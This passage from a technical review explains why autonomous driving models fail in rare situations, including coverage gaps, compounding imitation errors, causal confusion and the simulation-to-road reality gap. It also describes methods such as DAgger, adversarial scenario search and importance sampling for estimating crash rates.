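| More training steps | Help if training was only slow | Little effect | Little effect, or harm | Little effect |
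| New data | Little effect | Little effect | Help, even if routine | Help if they include the missing kinds |

"High" here means higher than a comparable network has achieved on the same data. Retraining with a different step size helps show whether the training procedure or the size of the network is the cause.

*CriticalScenes* (2026) trained two existing driving models on generated images of dangerous encounters, then ran them in NeuroNCAP, a separate closed-loop test of collision scenarios. One of the models, SparseDrive, chooses from a fixed list of candidate paths and originally crashed in 52.7% of runs. Lengthening the list from 18 paths to 27 without further training raised the crash rate to 57.0%, but training the longer-list version on the new scenes cut it to 28.2%. Detection of the relevant road user improved only from 93.5% to 96.7%, so better perception cannot explain the whole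 gain. These results are what one would expect from a coverage gap.

The other model, UniAD, improved only from 66.7% to 65.2%, although its open-loop predictions became much more accurate. New data can therefore fail to help even when they contain dangerous situations, and a small improvement does not prove that the original data were complete.

### Rare examples that a model learns slowly

A situation can appear in the data and still have almost no effect on the model. *FlowDrive* (2025) estimates that a million samples from nuPlan, a large driving dataset, might include about 350,000 of a stationary car but only one of a particular kind of lane change behind another vehicle. This shortage is close to a coverage gap, but there may also be a convergence problem.

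Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, explain the convergence problem with a simple model. Suppose each kind of example k has its own parameter wₖ and makes up a share πₖ of the data. Its slope in the average loss is then only πₖ times as large as it would be alone, so after t steps of size α

wₖ(t) = (1 − απₖ)ᵗ × wₖ(0)

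If a common kind of example makes up half the data, a step size of 2 removes its error in a single step. With the same step size, training takes about 4,600 steps to remove 99% of the error on a kind that is 1,000 times rarer. A much larger step size would make training diverge on the common kind, as it did for 5w².

They tested this idea on images of handwritten digits. Half the data came from ten common classes with about 5,000 images each, and half from about 10,000 rare classes with five images each. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare half. It used every example at every step, so the random noise that Liu and Feng blame for the curse of rarity cannot have caused this lack of progress. Adam, a training method that adjusts the step size for each parameter, made progress on both halves. Giving rare classes more weight also helped gradient descent in their experiments.

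Self-driving car researchers already use Adam and its variants, but Adam is not always better than gradient descent. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (2025) analyses sign descent, a simplified relative of Adam. As the problem grows, sign descent scales better than gradient descent if word frequencies fall slowly from common to rare words, but worse if they fall quickly.

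Small networks can also forget what they learn from rare examples. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained networks of different sizes on a mixture of 32 simple mathematical tasks. In one experiment, they withheld a rare task for 1,280 steps at a time. After each exposure, small networks briefly picked up the task, then lost it as training on common tasks overwrote it. Larger networks kept more of it and built on it at the next exposure. In the main experiment, training ten times longer did not reduce the loss further, even though the small networks could represent each task on its own. The researchers found the same effect of size in language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. They did not test driving models, but the mechanism does not depend on the subject of the data.

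Developers can find out which problem they have by calculating the training loss on the rare examples alone. If the loss is high, the model has not learned from the examples it has, and a larger network or more weight on those examples may help. If the loss is low but the model still fails on new examples of the same kind, the data need more variety, which repeating the same examples does not provide.

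### Small errors that carry a car into unfamiliar states

Imitation learning has a coverage gap that depends on the model itself, because its own small errors carry the car into positions that human drivers rarely reach. Ross and Bagnell calculated the possible cost in 2010. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the reasoning in an informal version:

1. A drive consists of H decisions. In any state the expert would visit, the model chooses wrongly with probability ε.
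2. The probability that the first error comes at decision t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1).
3. In the worst case, the car never recovers and loses one point at that decision and at every later one, or H − t + 1 points in all.
4. Adding up over all t gives an expected loss of at most εH(H + 1)/2, which grows with the square of H.

Since a drive cannot lose more than H points, Ross and Bagnell's bound is proportional to the smaller of H and εH². With an error rate of one in 1,000, a drive of 100 decisions loses about 4.9 points on average if the car never recovers from an error, compared with 0.1 if it recovers immediately. Doubling the drive to 200 decisions raises the loss without recovery to about 18.8. Real cars often recover, so 4.9 and 18.8 are worst-case figures rather than typical ones.

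Newer results suggest that more recordings of ordinary driving may not solve the problem. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), Naumann, Gu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained models on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving. Open-loop error kept falling throughout. In closed-loop simulation on two quiet highways, the average distance before the car left the road rose until the training set reached 256 hours, then stayed at about 1 km despite a further 32-fold increase in data. The researchers partly blame the unfamiliar states that a model reaches through its own errors. The simulator's images may also have contributed, though altering the training images to compensate did not help. A larger planning network did not help either.

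One remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), dates from 2011. *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?* (2026) describes the method and its later variants. The developer trains a policy on expert driving, lets the policy drive, and asks the expert what they would have done in the states it reached. The developer adds those answers to the data, retrains the policy and repeats. If the car drifts towards the kerb, the next version is therefore trained on examples of steering back.

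Asking human experts about so many states is expensive, and *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) argues that this makes the original method impractical for large driving datasets. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* states that in the worst case, DAgger does no better than plain imitation, because an expert's advice helps little in a state from which no action leads to safety.

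Recent versions use a computer program as the expert. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) applied this to SimLingo, an end-to-end model, in the CARLA simulator. Before the extra training, SimLingo was within a tenth of a second of a collision far more often in its own driving than in its training data. The method cut the share of such moments by 45% and raised the model's score on a standard benchmark by 5.0 points. Both training and tests were simulated, so the result does not show that the correction works on real roads.

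### Misleading cues

A model can also converge on the wrong cue for an action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera that shows both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A model can achieve a low training loss by braking whenever the light is on, without detecting pedestrians. When the model drives, no human driver presses the brake, so the light never comes on and the car does not stop.

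To test the problem, researchers added the expert's previous action to the input of models that learned simple control tasks and video games. Models with this extra input needed many more demonstrations to do as well as models without it, or failed completely. In Pong, the models with the extra input predicted the expert's moves in held-out data more accurately but scored fewer points when they played.

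De Haan and colleagues also reproduced results from an earlier driving experiment in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A model that received the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one that did not, but it covered about half the distance and averaged 6.49 collisions, compared with 3.38. The collision counts varied a lot, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Codevilla and colleagues found a similar failure, which they called the inertia problem, in their 2019 CARLA experiments. In recordings, a stationary car is nearly always still stationary a moment later. The model learned to associate low speed with not accelerating, so it stopped too often and had difficulty starting again. Adding data could even make driving in unfamiliar conditions worse, because routine examples accumulated faster than varied ones. Training the model to also estimate the car's speed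 from the camera image made it depend less on the speed reading.

These experiments are several years old, but newer models have similar weaknesses. *CausalVAD* (2026) reports that the planning error of VAD-tiny, an end-to-end model, rises sharply when its speed input is set to zero. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed all other vehicles from simulated scenes. This should make driving easier, but their models left the road more often. The effect shrank with more training data, but it suggests that the models had been using other cars to tell where the road went.

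Models that explain their decisions in words can have the same problem. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) cites a benchmark in which a model's accuracy on questions about cause and effect did not correlate with the accuracy of its planned paths.

The data contain too few cases in which the cue and the true cause disagree, such as a pedestrian in the road while the brake light is still off. In recordings of good drivers, this happens only in the moment before the driver brakes. The problem doesn't look like a convergence failure, because training loss and held-out loss are both low. It also doesn't look like an ordinary coverage gap, because the data contain plenty of pedestrians and braking.

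More recordings of the same kind may therefore not help. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a robot-control model in which copying part of the input solves the training problem exactly, so no amount of data removes the shortcut. It also notes a dispute over whether such failures are really causal confusion or another effect of a model's own errors on its later inputs. Letting the model drive and correcting it addresses both possible causes, so developers can often act without settling the dispute.

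### Dangerous states that reinforcement learning never visits

In reinforcement learning, the policy's actions determine what data it gets. Suppose a policy has learned to stay behind slow lorries on a two-lane road. Because it never overtakes, it never faces an oncoming car while in the opposite lane, and that situation contributes nothing to the gradient. Training can therefore converge to a stationary point without the policy having learned how to handle it.

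This is a coverage gap in the experience that the policy generates, and it keeps training from converging to a good policy even though the training objective has stopped improving. Reaching the dangerous state may not be enough if every path the model tries there earns the same reward, which Theodoridis and colleagues often found to be the case.

Self-play can produce more varied experience by filling the road with copies of the policy. Wu and colleagues explain that the traffic becomes more capable as the policy improves, which creates harder interactions without anyone designing them. But copies of one policy may share its habits and never behave like a drunk driver. Some developers add an imitation term to make the policy drive more like people, but Wu and colleagues point out that this also keeps it close to recorded behaviour and limits exploration.

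The choice of starting scenes also affects how a model drives. In *RAD-2* (2026), a model trained by reinforcement learning only on scenes chosen to teach efficient driving became substantially less safe. One trained only on safety scenes became less efficient, and training on a mix of both gave the best balance.

A high reward can also hide a badly written objective. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies by self-play on a map of a real city. The policies learned to exploit the reward at traffic lights. They also had no incentive to stop at stop signs, and more exploration would not have fixed this because the reward did not require stopping. Reinforcement learning can also fail to converge. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* calls such methods "notoriously unstable to tune".

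### Does a falling average loss help with rare cases?

Scaling studies measure how performance changes with more data, larger networks or more computation. Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models, with up to 118 million parameters, on data from 447,000 hours of human driving. Loss fell smoothly as computation increased. Their results imply that ten times as much computation is best used to train a network about 4.3 times as large on about 2.8 times as many examples.

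Waymo's closed-loop failures fell too, which is more encouraging than NVIDIA's plateau at 256 hours, but the studies differed widely. Waymo's models received the positions of nearby road users, while NVIDIA's interpreted camera images. Waymo also counted a simulated drive as a failure if the car made much more or less progress than the human driver, so fewer failures do not necessarily mean fewer crashes.

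Both studies found diminishing returns. Naumann and colleagues estimated that after 8,192 hours, reducing the error in the predicted endpoint by another 1% would take about 4,000 more hours of driving, and a 5% reduction would take 273,000. Their earlier estimates had mostly been too optimistic. A larger image network matched the smaller one's accuracy with about 3,000 hours instead of 8,192, so part of the apparent need for data came from the smaller network's size. For models that generate driving video, *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) fits a similar curve. According to that curve, making the model infinitely large with the same amount of training would remove only about 28% of the largest model's remaining loss.

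These averages mostly measure routine driving. In 91.8% of the examples in NVIDIA's data, the car was keeping to its lane. Suppose rare situations make up 0.03% of driving, as in Waymo's logs, and have an average loss of 10, compared with 1 for routine driving. If the loss on routine driving falls by 1% while the loss on rare situations doubles, the overall average still falls by 0.7%. A developer who looked only at the average would conclude that the model had improved.

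A smooth loss curve can also hide sudden changes in what a model has learned. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked the loss on individual words and word fragments through more than 100 training runs of language models. The loss on each one typically stayed level, dropped quickly and levelled off again. The average fell smoothly because these drops came at different times. If driving models learn the same way, a steadily falling average does not show whether the model has learned to handle a particular danger.

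Jeon and colleagues looked for such knowledge inside driving models by training simple classifiers to read the expected positions of nearby vehicles from a network's internal values. With more data, the networks drove better and paid less attention to distant traffic. But the signal for a vehicle they were about to hit became strong only in the last second (ten time steps) before the collision, too late to avoid it. When the researchers altered the internal prediction for another vehicle, the planned path changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation model and 37 of 58 for the reinforcement-learning model. Late predictions are therefore a plausible cause of the crashes, although the researchers saw these changes only in the networks' internal plans, not in completed drives.

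Scale can still help with rare cases. *STELLAR* (2026) reports that enlarging a perception model from 96 million to 483 million parameters reduced errors by 25% on a benchmark of rare and difficult cases. Average error can understate improvement on difficult cases. In *Driving, Fast or Slow?* (2026), a method for correcting motion predictions barely changed the average error, but its benefit in the hardest tenth of scenarios was 8.9 to 18.7 times its average benefit. Researchers could detect both results only because they scored the difficult cases separately, which they cannot do for situations missing from the test data as well as the training data.

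## When the simulator differs from the road

A simulator can include a dangerous situation that a car will meet on the road and still give the wrong result. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) when it starts braking for a stationary van 20 metres ahead. In the simulator, the brakes slow it by 6 metres per second every second, so it stops after 18.75 metres. On the real road, they slow it by only 5. The car would need 22.5 metres to stop, so it hits the van at 18 km/h.

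This mismatch between simulation and road is called the reality gap. The data includes the stationary van, so this is not a coverage gap, but the simulator gets the car's brakes wrong. Adding thousands more simulated vans would not help, because the car would approach each one with the same unrealistic brakes. The developer has to measure how the real car brakes and correct the simulator.

The same error can change the result of one test but not another. If the van were 30 metres away, the car would stop in time both in the simulator and on the road. Fidelity, or how accurately a model reproduces chosen properties of the real thing, is therefore only meaningful for a particular purpose. For example, a simulator with crude graphics may be excellent for testing brakes even though it is useless for testing cameras.

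### Where the errors come from

Lambertenghi and colleagues' 2026 review of research on the reality gap divides a test set-up into six components, each of which can be real or simulated. Several of these examples come from *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), for which Fremont, Kim and colleagues ran the same tests in a simulator and with a full-size car on a Californian test track.

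- Scenario: the road and conditions such as the weather. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope accurately.
- Actors: the other road users. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020), researchers ran identical scenarios in two commercial simulators, and the cars and pedestrians moved differently.
- Perception: the sensors and the data they supply. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, found that a small car's simulated depth readings were wrong by 11 cm on average.
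- Localization: the car's estimate of its own position. Fremont and colleagues list GPS error as a possible reason why a real car might start a test from a different place than the simulated one.
- Actuation: steering, throttle, brakes and the way the vehicle moves. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compared a simulated car with a real one as each spun round from reverse. The simulator gave 3.5 to 11 times the real peak sideways acceleration, but only about a tenth of the real peak body roll.
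- Control: the driving software and the computer that runs it. Fremont and colleagues used different hardware in the car and in the simulation, which can change the timing of decisions. At 54 km/h, a delay of a tenth of a second moves the start of braking by 1.5 metres.

These errors can also cancel out. If simulated brakes are too strong but the simulated camera detects obstacles too late, the simulated car may happen to stop where a real car would. Correcting only the camera would then make the simulator's results less accurate.

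### False confidence and false alarms

A simulated test gives false confidence when a system passes it but would fail the same test on the road, and a false alarm when the system fails it but would pass on the road.

False alarms waste time because engineers search the driving system for a fault that is in the simulator. False confidence is more dangerous because engineers don't know which tests to examine. For example, a system might pass 9,800 of 10,000 simulated tests, and half of the 200 failures might be false alarms. Engineers can examine all 200 to find which ones are real. But if 1% of the passes would be failures on the road, another 98 failures are hidden among the 9,800 passes.

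A developer can reduce false confidence by requiring a larger safety margin in simulation, such as counting any stop within five metres of an obstacle as a failure. This produces more false alarms, so Lambertenghi and colleagues want researchers to report how often each kind of error occurs.

### The same tests on real vehicles

Fremont and colleagues tested a car turning right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed, hesitated and walked on. They simulated 1,294 versions, varying when the pedestrian set off, how far she walked before hesitating and how long she waited. In about 2% of them, the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian, which they counted as unsafe. They then chose seven versions and ran them 23 times on a test track, using a dummy on a motorised platform.

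The simulator predicted that eight of the track runs would be unsafe, and five of them were (62.5%), including one collision. It predicted that 15 would be safe, and 14 of them were (93.3%). In the exception, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. The simulated distance was as large as in the versions the researchers considered clearly safe. The only warning was that small changes to the pedestrian's timing made the simulated car fail.

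One failure in 15 runs is not enough to establish a rate of false confidence. Even if the runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 32%. The track results also varied. The closest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres in five runs of one version, partly because a person had to start the dummy by hand. Some of the disagreement therefore came from the track test rather than the simulator.

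To reduce that problem, the researchers fed the timings from four track runs back into the simulator and repeated each simulation five times. The repeats differed more from the real drive than from one another. The researchers concluded that the simulator was useful for choosing track tests but not accurate enough to guarantee how the real car would behave.

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco had more control over their experiment because they used a small car on indoor tracks. They tested an end-to-end network trained on real camera images and a modular system that detected obstacles with lidar. Besides pure simulation and real driving, they used two hybrid setups. In "vehicle-in-the-loop" tests, a real car moved but its software received simulated sensor data. In "mixed reality" tests, the software received real sensor data with virtual objects added.

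A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane.

| Test | Simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Real car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end system, obstacle on a bend | 5 of 5 failed | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular system, obstacle on a bend | 0 of 8 failed | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 failed | Not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

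The top row is a false alarm. The network probably drove badly because it had trained on real images and the simulated ones looked very different.

In the middle row, the simulation results gave false confidence. When the researchers gave the modular system's planner the exact position of every obstacle, it completed all eight runs both in simulation and on the real track, so the failures came from the lidar perception. They hadn't appeared in simulation because the simulator gave the perception system unrealistically clean data.

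A coverage gap and a reality gap combined in the unfamiliar room. The network was trained on data from a single room, so it had never seen the new background. The simulator probably did not reveal this because its simplified images did not reproduce the new surroundings.

Mixed reality gave the same number of failures as the real car in all three tests, but it needs a real vehicle, so developers cannot run it millions of times. The researchers also note that their simulator was not fully photorealistic, which may have exaggerated the gap. They expect similar problems, to a different degree, with full-size cars and industrial simulators. *Mind the Gap!* (2021), an earlier comparison of a small car with its virtual copy, also found that only some test results carried over to the real car.

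### Agreement between simulators

Running a test in several simulators is cheaper than setting up a test on a track. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) searched for roads on which three lane-keeping systems would leave their lane. On one 70-metre road with three bends, one of these systems stayed in its lane in one simulator but left it in two others.

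When the researchers searched with a single simulator, only 47% of the failures they found also occurred in the other simulators. When they searched with two at once and favoured roads on which both gave the same result, the share rose to 70%. This method helps engineers avoid investigating failures caused by the quirks of one simulator.

No physical car took part, so the 70% measures agreement between simulators, not with real roads. Simulators can share a mistake, such as assuming every road surface is dry. Giving less attention to failures that occur in only one simulator is also risky, because that simulator may be the only one that is right.

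### What 235 studies measured

Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed how researchers across the field deal with the reality gap. Their database search returned 4,195 publications from 2018 onwards. They removed 1,009 that lacked verifiable peer review, screened the rest and kept 235 studies.

Of these studies, 179 (76%) tried to reduce the gap, and the other 56 only measured it. Most (222, or 94%) reported some form of validation or measurement, but this could mean comparing generated images with recorded ones, or asking people how realistic a scene looked, rather than testing with a real vehicle. A total of 132 studies made direct or matched comparisons between simulation and reality, and 91 reported no physical equipment.

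The review sorts measurements relevant to the gap into four types: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 studies used more than one type, nine used at least three, and three used all four. A sensor error affects a safety result only through the car's behaviour, so a study that reports only image quality cannot show whether better images would have changed whether the car crashed. Studies that measure several types can trace these effects, but the review did not establish how many of the 61 did so.

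The review also doesn't show how often simulator results are wrong or which remedies work best. It counts publications rather than successes, and a method that improves a poor simulator can still leave it too inaccurate to rely on. The review leaves out unpublished company work, and researchers may be less likely to publish failed attempts. Companies may therefore have better or worse evidence than the published studies suggest.

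Lambertenghi and colleagues call for collections of paired tests that record how often simulation and reality agree, how often a system passes only in simulation, and how often it passes only in reality. Without such data, a developer cannot tell how reliably a pass in simulation predicts a pass on the road. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) also lists the effect of simulator fidelity on safety claims among the field's unresolved questions.

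### Why people are harder to simulate than brakes

Engineers can check simulated brakes by giving a real car and a simulated one the same command and comparing where they stop. When Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco tested how their small car moved, five runs of each test were enough to show that the simulated car's left turns had a radius 45% smaller than the real car's.

A simulated pedestrian has no single correct response. One real person waits at the kerb, another runs, and either may do something different the next day. A developer must therefore check how often each behaviour occurs. If one pedestrian in 1,000 steps out without looking, estimating that rate to within about 10% takes around 100 such events, or 100,000 observed crossings. A simulator in which everybody looked first would match 99.9% of real pedestrians but leave out the ones most likely to cause a crash.

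People also respond to the car, so researchers cannot use a recording to confirm how a simulated driver should react when the car behaves differently than it did in the recording. They cannot fill this gap by staging real emergencies with members of the public or by using track dummies. The dummy in Fremont and colleagues' tests, for example, walked at a fixed 1 metre per second and hesitated on schedule, whatever the car did.

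Mistakes in simulating other drivers can easily produce false confidence in a driving policy. If simulated drivers always brake to let a merging car in, for example, a policy that forces its way into traffic will look safe.

Research on this problem is uneven. In Lambertenghi and colleagues' review, 50 studies addressed the realism of traffic, but only 12 addressed pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. Only one study compared how people drove a real vehicle with how they drove in virtual reality. Some researchers put a real pedestrian into a mixed-reality test, which captures real reactions, but only from a few people at a time. Others use human judgements to make simulated traffic more realistic. This can remove obviously strange behaviour, but a viewer cannot tell whether a plausible mistake happens as often as it does on real roads.

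### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A perception system may give the same answer for a real image and its synthetic copy but use different parts of each. For example, a steering system might follow the lane markings in the real image but respond to an odd pattern in the sky of the synthetic one. Passing the simulated test would then be poor evidence of how the system performs on real roads. Similarly, a model that brakes in response to a dashboard light can score well without detecting pedestrians.

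Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) tested for this problem in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*. They used ten image generators to make synthetic counterparts of 96 real driving images. Three fixed perception systems then processed the images, with one estimating a steering angle, one marking the drivable area and one finding lane lines.

For each image, the researchers searched for a small change to the pixels that would shift the system's output by a set amount. The pixels that had to change most show which parts of the image the output depended on. They averaged these changes over a grid of 16 by 16 squares and compared the real and synthetic maps:

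D = (1/256) × Σ (Mᵣ − Mₛ)²

Mᵣ and Mₛ are the values in the same square of the real and synthetic maps, and the sum runs over all 256 squares. A large D means the system relied on different evidence.

To check the method, the researchers trained one copy of the steering system to rely on a small planted patch and another to keep using the road. Both copies matched the original system's answers equally well, but D was 2.1 times as large for the copy that relied on the patch, and its map correctly pointed to the patch. For steering, then, the method detected a difference that the answers did not reveal. A similar check did not work for the other two systems.

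In 426 of the main experiment's 2,880 comparisons (14.8%), the comparison looked faithful but the system relied on noticeably different evidence. Chance would produce 13.5% if the two properties were unrelated, and the small excess does not mean that realistic images are especially misleading. Agreement between the answers was at most weakly related to agreement between the evidence, and the direction of that relationship varied from system to system. A matching answer was therefore little reassurance that the system had used the same evidence.

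The 14.8% is not a rate of dangerous errors. The researchers defined "faithful" and "different" by ranking their own results, and three of the ten generators produced poor images. The main test covered only three driving scenes, with no car in motion. A second method of mapping the evidence ranked the results quite differently for two of the three systems. Safaei and colleagues therefore present the method as a way to find suspicious cases, not to certify a simulator. Training the generators to preserve the evidence did not significantly improve results.

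### Do learned simulators narrow the gap or hide it?

Learned simulators use neural networks to rebuild recorded scenes or generate new ones. Their images can look much more like a real road than those from hand-built simulators. Some evidence suggests these simulators can also help predict real driving.

*Sim2Val* (2025) used a learned simulator that rebuilds recorded drives. Its researchers measured the same quantity, such as the closest distance to another vehicle, in real drives and in simulated versions of them. They combined these pairs with extra simulated drives using a statistical method called control variates. In its basic form, the estimate of real performance is

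estimate = R − β(S_paired − S_all)

R is the average over the real drives, S_paired is the simulated average for those same drives, S_all is the simulated average over a much larger set, and β sets the size of the correction. Suppose the real average is 8.0 metres, and the simulator gives 8.3 metres for the same drives but 8.6 for the larger set. The real sample was probably a little harder than usual, so with β = 1 the estimate rises to 8.3 metres. A constant simulator error cancels out because it affects both simulated averages equally.

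For estimating closest distances at intersections, 138 real drives paired with simulated versions were as precise as 807 real drives alone would have been. The method does not require a perfect simulator. If simulated results follow real ones only loosely, the developer mainly needs more real drives. But the correction holds only for the kinds of driving in the real sample. The simulator was also rebuilding drives that had already happened, so the result does not show what it would do if a new driving policy swerved where the recorded car had braked.

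Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that a learned simulator that matches recordings may still be wrong once the car leaves the recorded path. The network then has to fill in whatever the cameras missed, usually with something plausible. Many of a crude simulator's errors are obvious, but nobody could tell from a realistic image of an empty pavement that a child should be standing there. Safaei and colleagues also found that a system may respond differently to a realistic image than to a real one.

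Learned simulators probably narrow the gap between simulation and real roads in situations close to recorded drives, but make the remaining errors harder to notice in situations further from them. Developers can test this by having a real car depart from a recorded route on a track and comparing the result with the simulator's prediction. They must not train the simulator or the driving model on the track data. They also need to reconsider earlier comparisons after each simulator update, because retraining can make the simulator more accurate in some conditions and less accurate in others.

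## Generating rare situations on purpose

Developers can create rare situations instead of waiting for them to turn up in recorded driving. They can alter a recording, reconstruct a crash, search for situations that make the system fail, or have a generative model produce a new scene. They can use these scenes to train or test the system. Training scenes only have to teach a useful response, so dangerous ones can be far more common than in real traffic. To estimate a crash rate, developers must also know how often each scene would occur on the road.

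### Varying recorded scenes

The simplest method starts with a recorded event, such as a pedestrian crossing in front of the car.

1. Software converts the recording into a simulated scene, with a position and speed for each road user.
2. An engineer chooses which properties to vary, such as when the pedestrian sets off and how fast she walks.
3. The simulator runs the driving system through many combinations of values.
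4. The developer keeps the runs that end in a crash or a near miss, to study them or train on them.

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling the Effects of Synthetic Data on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, built a simulator that recreates recorded scenes and adds new traffic that interacts with the car. It works for both training and testing, and they report that its data significantly improved how well end-to-end models generalised.

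In *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, Chandra Shekar and Arab (2025) tested a simulated car in six kinds of encounter, such as a child running out between vehicles. They based the encounters on written hazard descriptions rather than recordings, and measured coverage of five properties: the car's speed (seven values), the pedestrian's or cyclist's speed (five), the angle of approach (eight), the starting distance (nine) and the time of appearance (six). These five properties alone give 15,120 combinations. After more than 1,000 runs, they reported 100% coverage because every value had appeared at least once. Nine well-chosen runs could also reach 100%, since no property has more than nine values, but 1,000 runs can test at most about 7% of the combinations. Their stricter measure, the share of high-risk combinations tested, was 87%. Neither figure accounts for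 conditions outside the five properties, such as how slippery the road is.

### Rebuilding crashes that happened

Crash records show which situations have already hurt people. An analyst uses police reports, marks on the road and vehicle damage to estimate how everyone moved in the last few seconds before the crash. The analyst then replaces one of the drivers with the automated system in a simulation and checks whether the crash still happens.

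Waymo tested its system this way on fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, part of the area where it ran its first robotaxi service. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon et al., 2021) reconstructs crashes that human drivers had between 2008 and 2017. In 52 simulations, the system replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and it avoided all 52. In another 39, it replaced the driver who had to respond. It avoided 32 of those crashes (82%) and made four less severe. The other three, in which another vehicle struck it from behind, were unchanged.

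The 39 responses are better evidence of skill in an emergency, because a system that stops at red lights and obeys the speed limit will avoid most crashes that begin with somebody breaking those rules, even if it reacts slowly.

### Searching for failures

Adversarial search looks for scenes that a particular system handles badly, whether or not anyone has recorded them. In mathematical form, the developer looks for

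ξ* = arg max L(θ; ξ)

where ξ is a scenario, θ stands for the driving system's parameters, which stay fixed during the search, and L is a loss that rises as the system drives worse. A search program runs a scenario, measures how close the car came to a crash, changes the other road users' behaviour to make the result worse, and repeats.

A program cannot easily calculate how each change to a scene affects a large driving model, especially when a simulator has to draw new images every time. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains a simpler copy of the model for which the program can calculate these effects. The program adjusts a scene step by step until the copy fails, and then produces images of the scene, which the researchers use to train the original model. The paper also cites a benchmark of adversarial scenes on which end-to-end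 models collided up to 26 times as often as on ordinary recordings. This result shows how easily a search can find failures, but it doesn't measure how often they would happen on the road.

*SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes other weaknesses of searching only for crashes. The program may exploit a quirk of the simulator or find the same kind of crash repeatedly. If the driving policy is poor, nearly every scene produces a crash, so the search yields little information. Similar crashes can also have different causes that call for different training, such as noticing a vehicle too late or steering indecisively.

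SPHINX therefore diagnoses a policy's failures before it generates anything:

1. The policy drives in a simulator. Software records which parts of each image influenced its commands, how uncertain the commands were and how abruptly they changed.
2. Each moment gets a score, ρ = aΓ + bU + cΔ. Γ is the share of influence that came from irrelevant parts of the image, such as the sky, U is the uncertainty, Δ is the change in the commands, and a, b and c set how much each one counts.
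3. A vision-language model examines the moments with the highest scores and describes what went wrong.
4. A language model turns the description into a new scenario. Software repairs or rejects scenarios that the simulator cannot run, that defy physics, or in which the other traffic breaks the rules.
5. The researchers retrain the policy on its original data plus the new scenarios, then start again.

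In one example, a vehicle on the wrong side of the road came towards the car. The policy kept the throttle open and braked only when a collision was imminent. This failure was diagnosed as hesitation because the vehicle had been visible for some time. After training on scenarios that required early braking, the policy released the throttle and braked steadily as the vehicle approached.

### Importance sampling

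Adversarial search can show that a system fails, but developers also want to know how often it would fail in real traffic. Suppose one simulated run in a million ends in a crash. With random testing, the relative error of the estimated crash rate is about one divided by the square root of the number of crashes seen. Reducing the error to 10% therefore requires 100 crashes, or about 100 million runs.

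Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making dangerous scenes more common and then correcting for it. Let p(x) be the probability of scene x in real traffic and q(x) its probability in the test. Each crash counts not as one but as

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

and the estimated crash rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of runs. A scene that appears 1,000 times too often counts for a thousandth as much, so the average comes out right.

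In a hypothetical simulator, the only danger is a car cutting in at very short range. This happens in one ordinary run in 100,000, and the system crashes in a tenth of these cases, which gives one crash per million runs. The developer changes the simulator so that the cut-in happens in half of all runs.

- The weight of each cut-in is 0.00001 / 0.5 = 0.00002.
- The system now crashes in 5% of runs, so the estimate averages 0.05 × 0.00002, which is still one in a million.
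- The variance per run is 0.05 × 0.00002² − 0.000001², or 19 times the square of the crash rate.
- A 10% error therefore takes 19 / 0.1² = 1,900 runs, about 53,000 times fewer than random testing.

This result is correct only if p describes real traffic accurately. If such cut-ins are twice as common as the developer believes, the true rate is two crashes per million, and more runs will not correct the estimate.

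The test must also be able to produce every kind of crash, so q(x) must be above zero wherever a crash can happen. Suppose a quarter of real crashes involve debris on the road, and the test never includes debris. The estimate will settle at three-quarters of the true rate, with a small margin of error that makes it look reliable.

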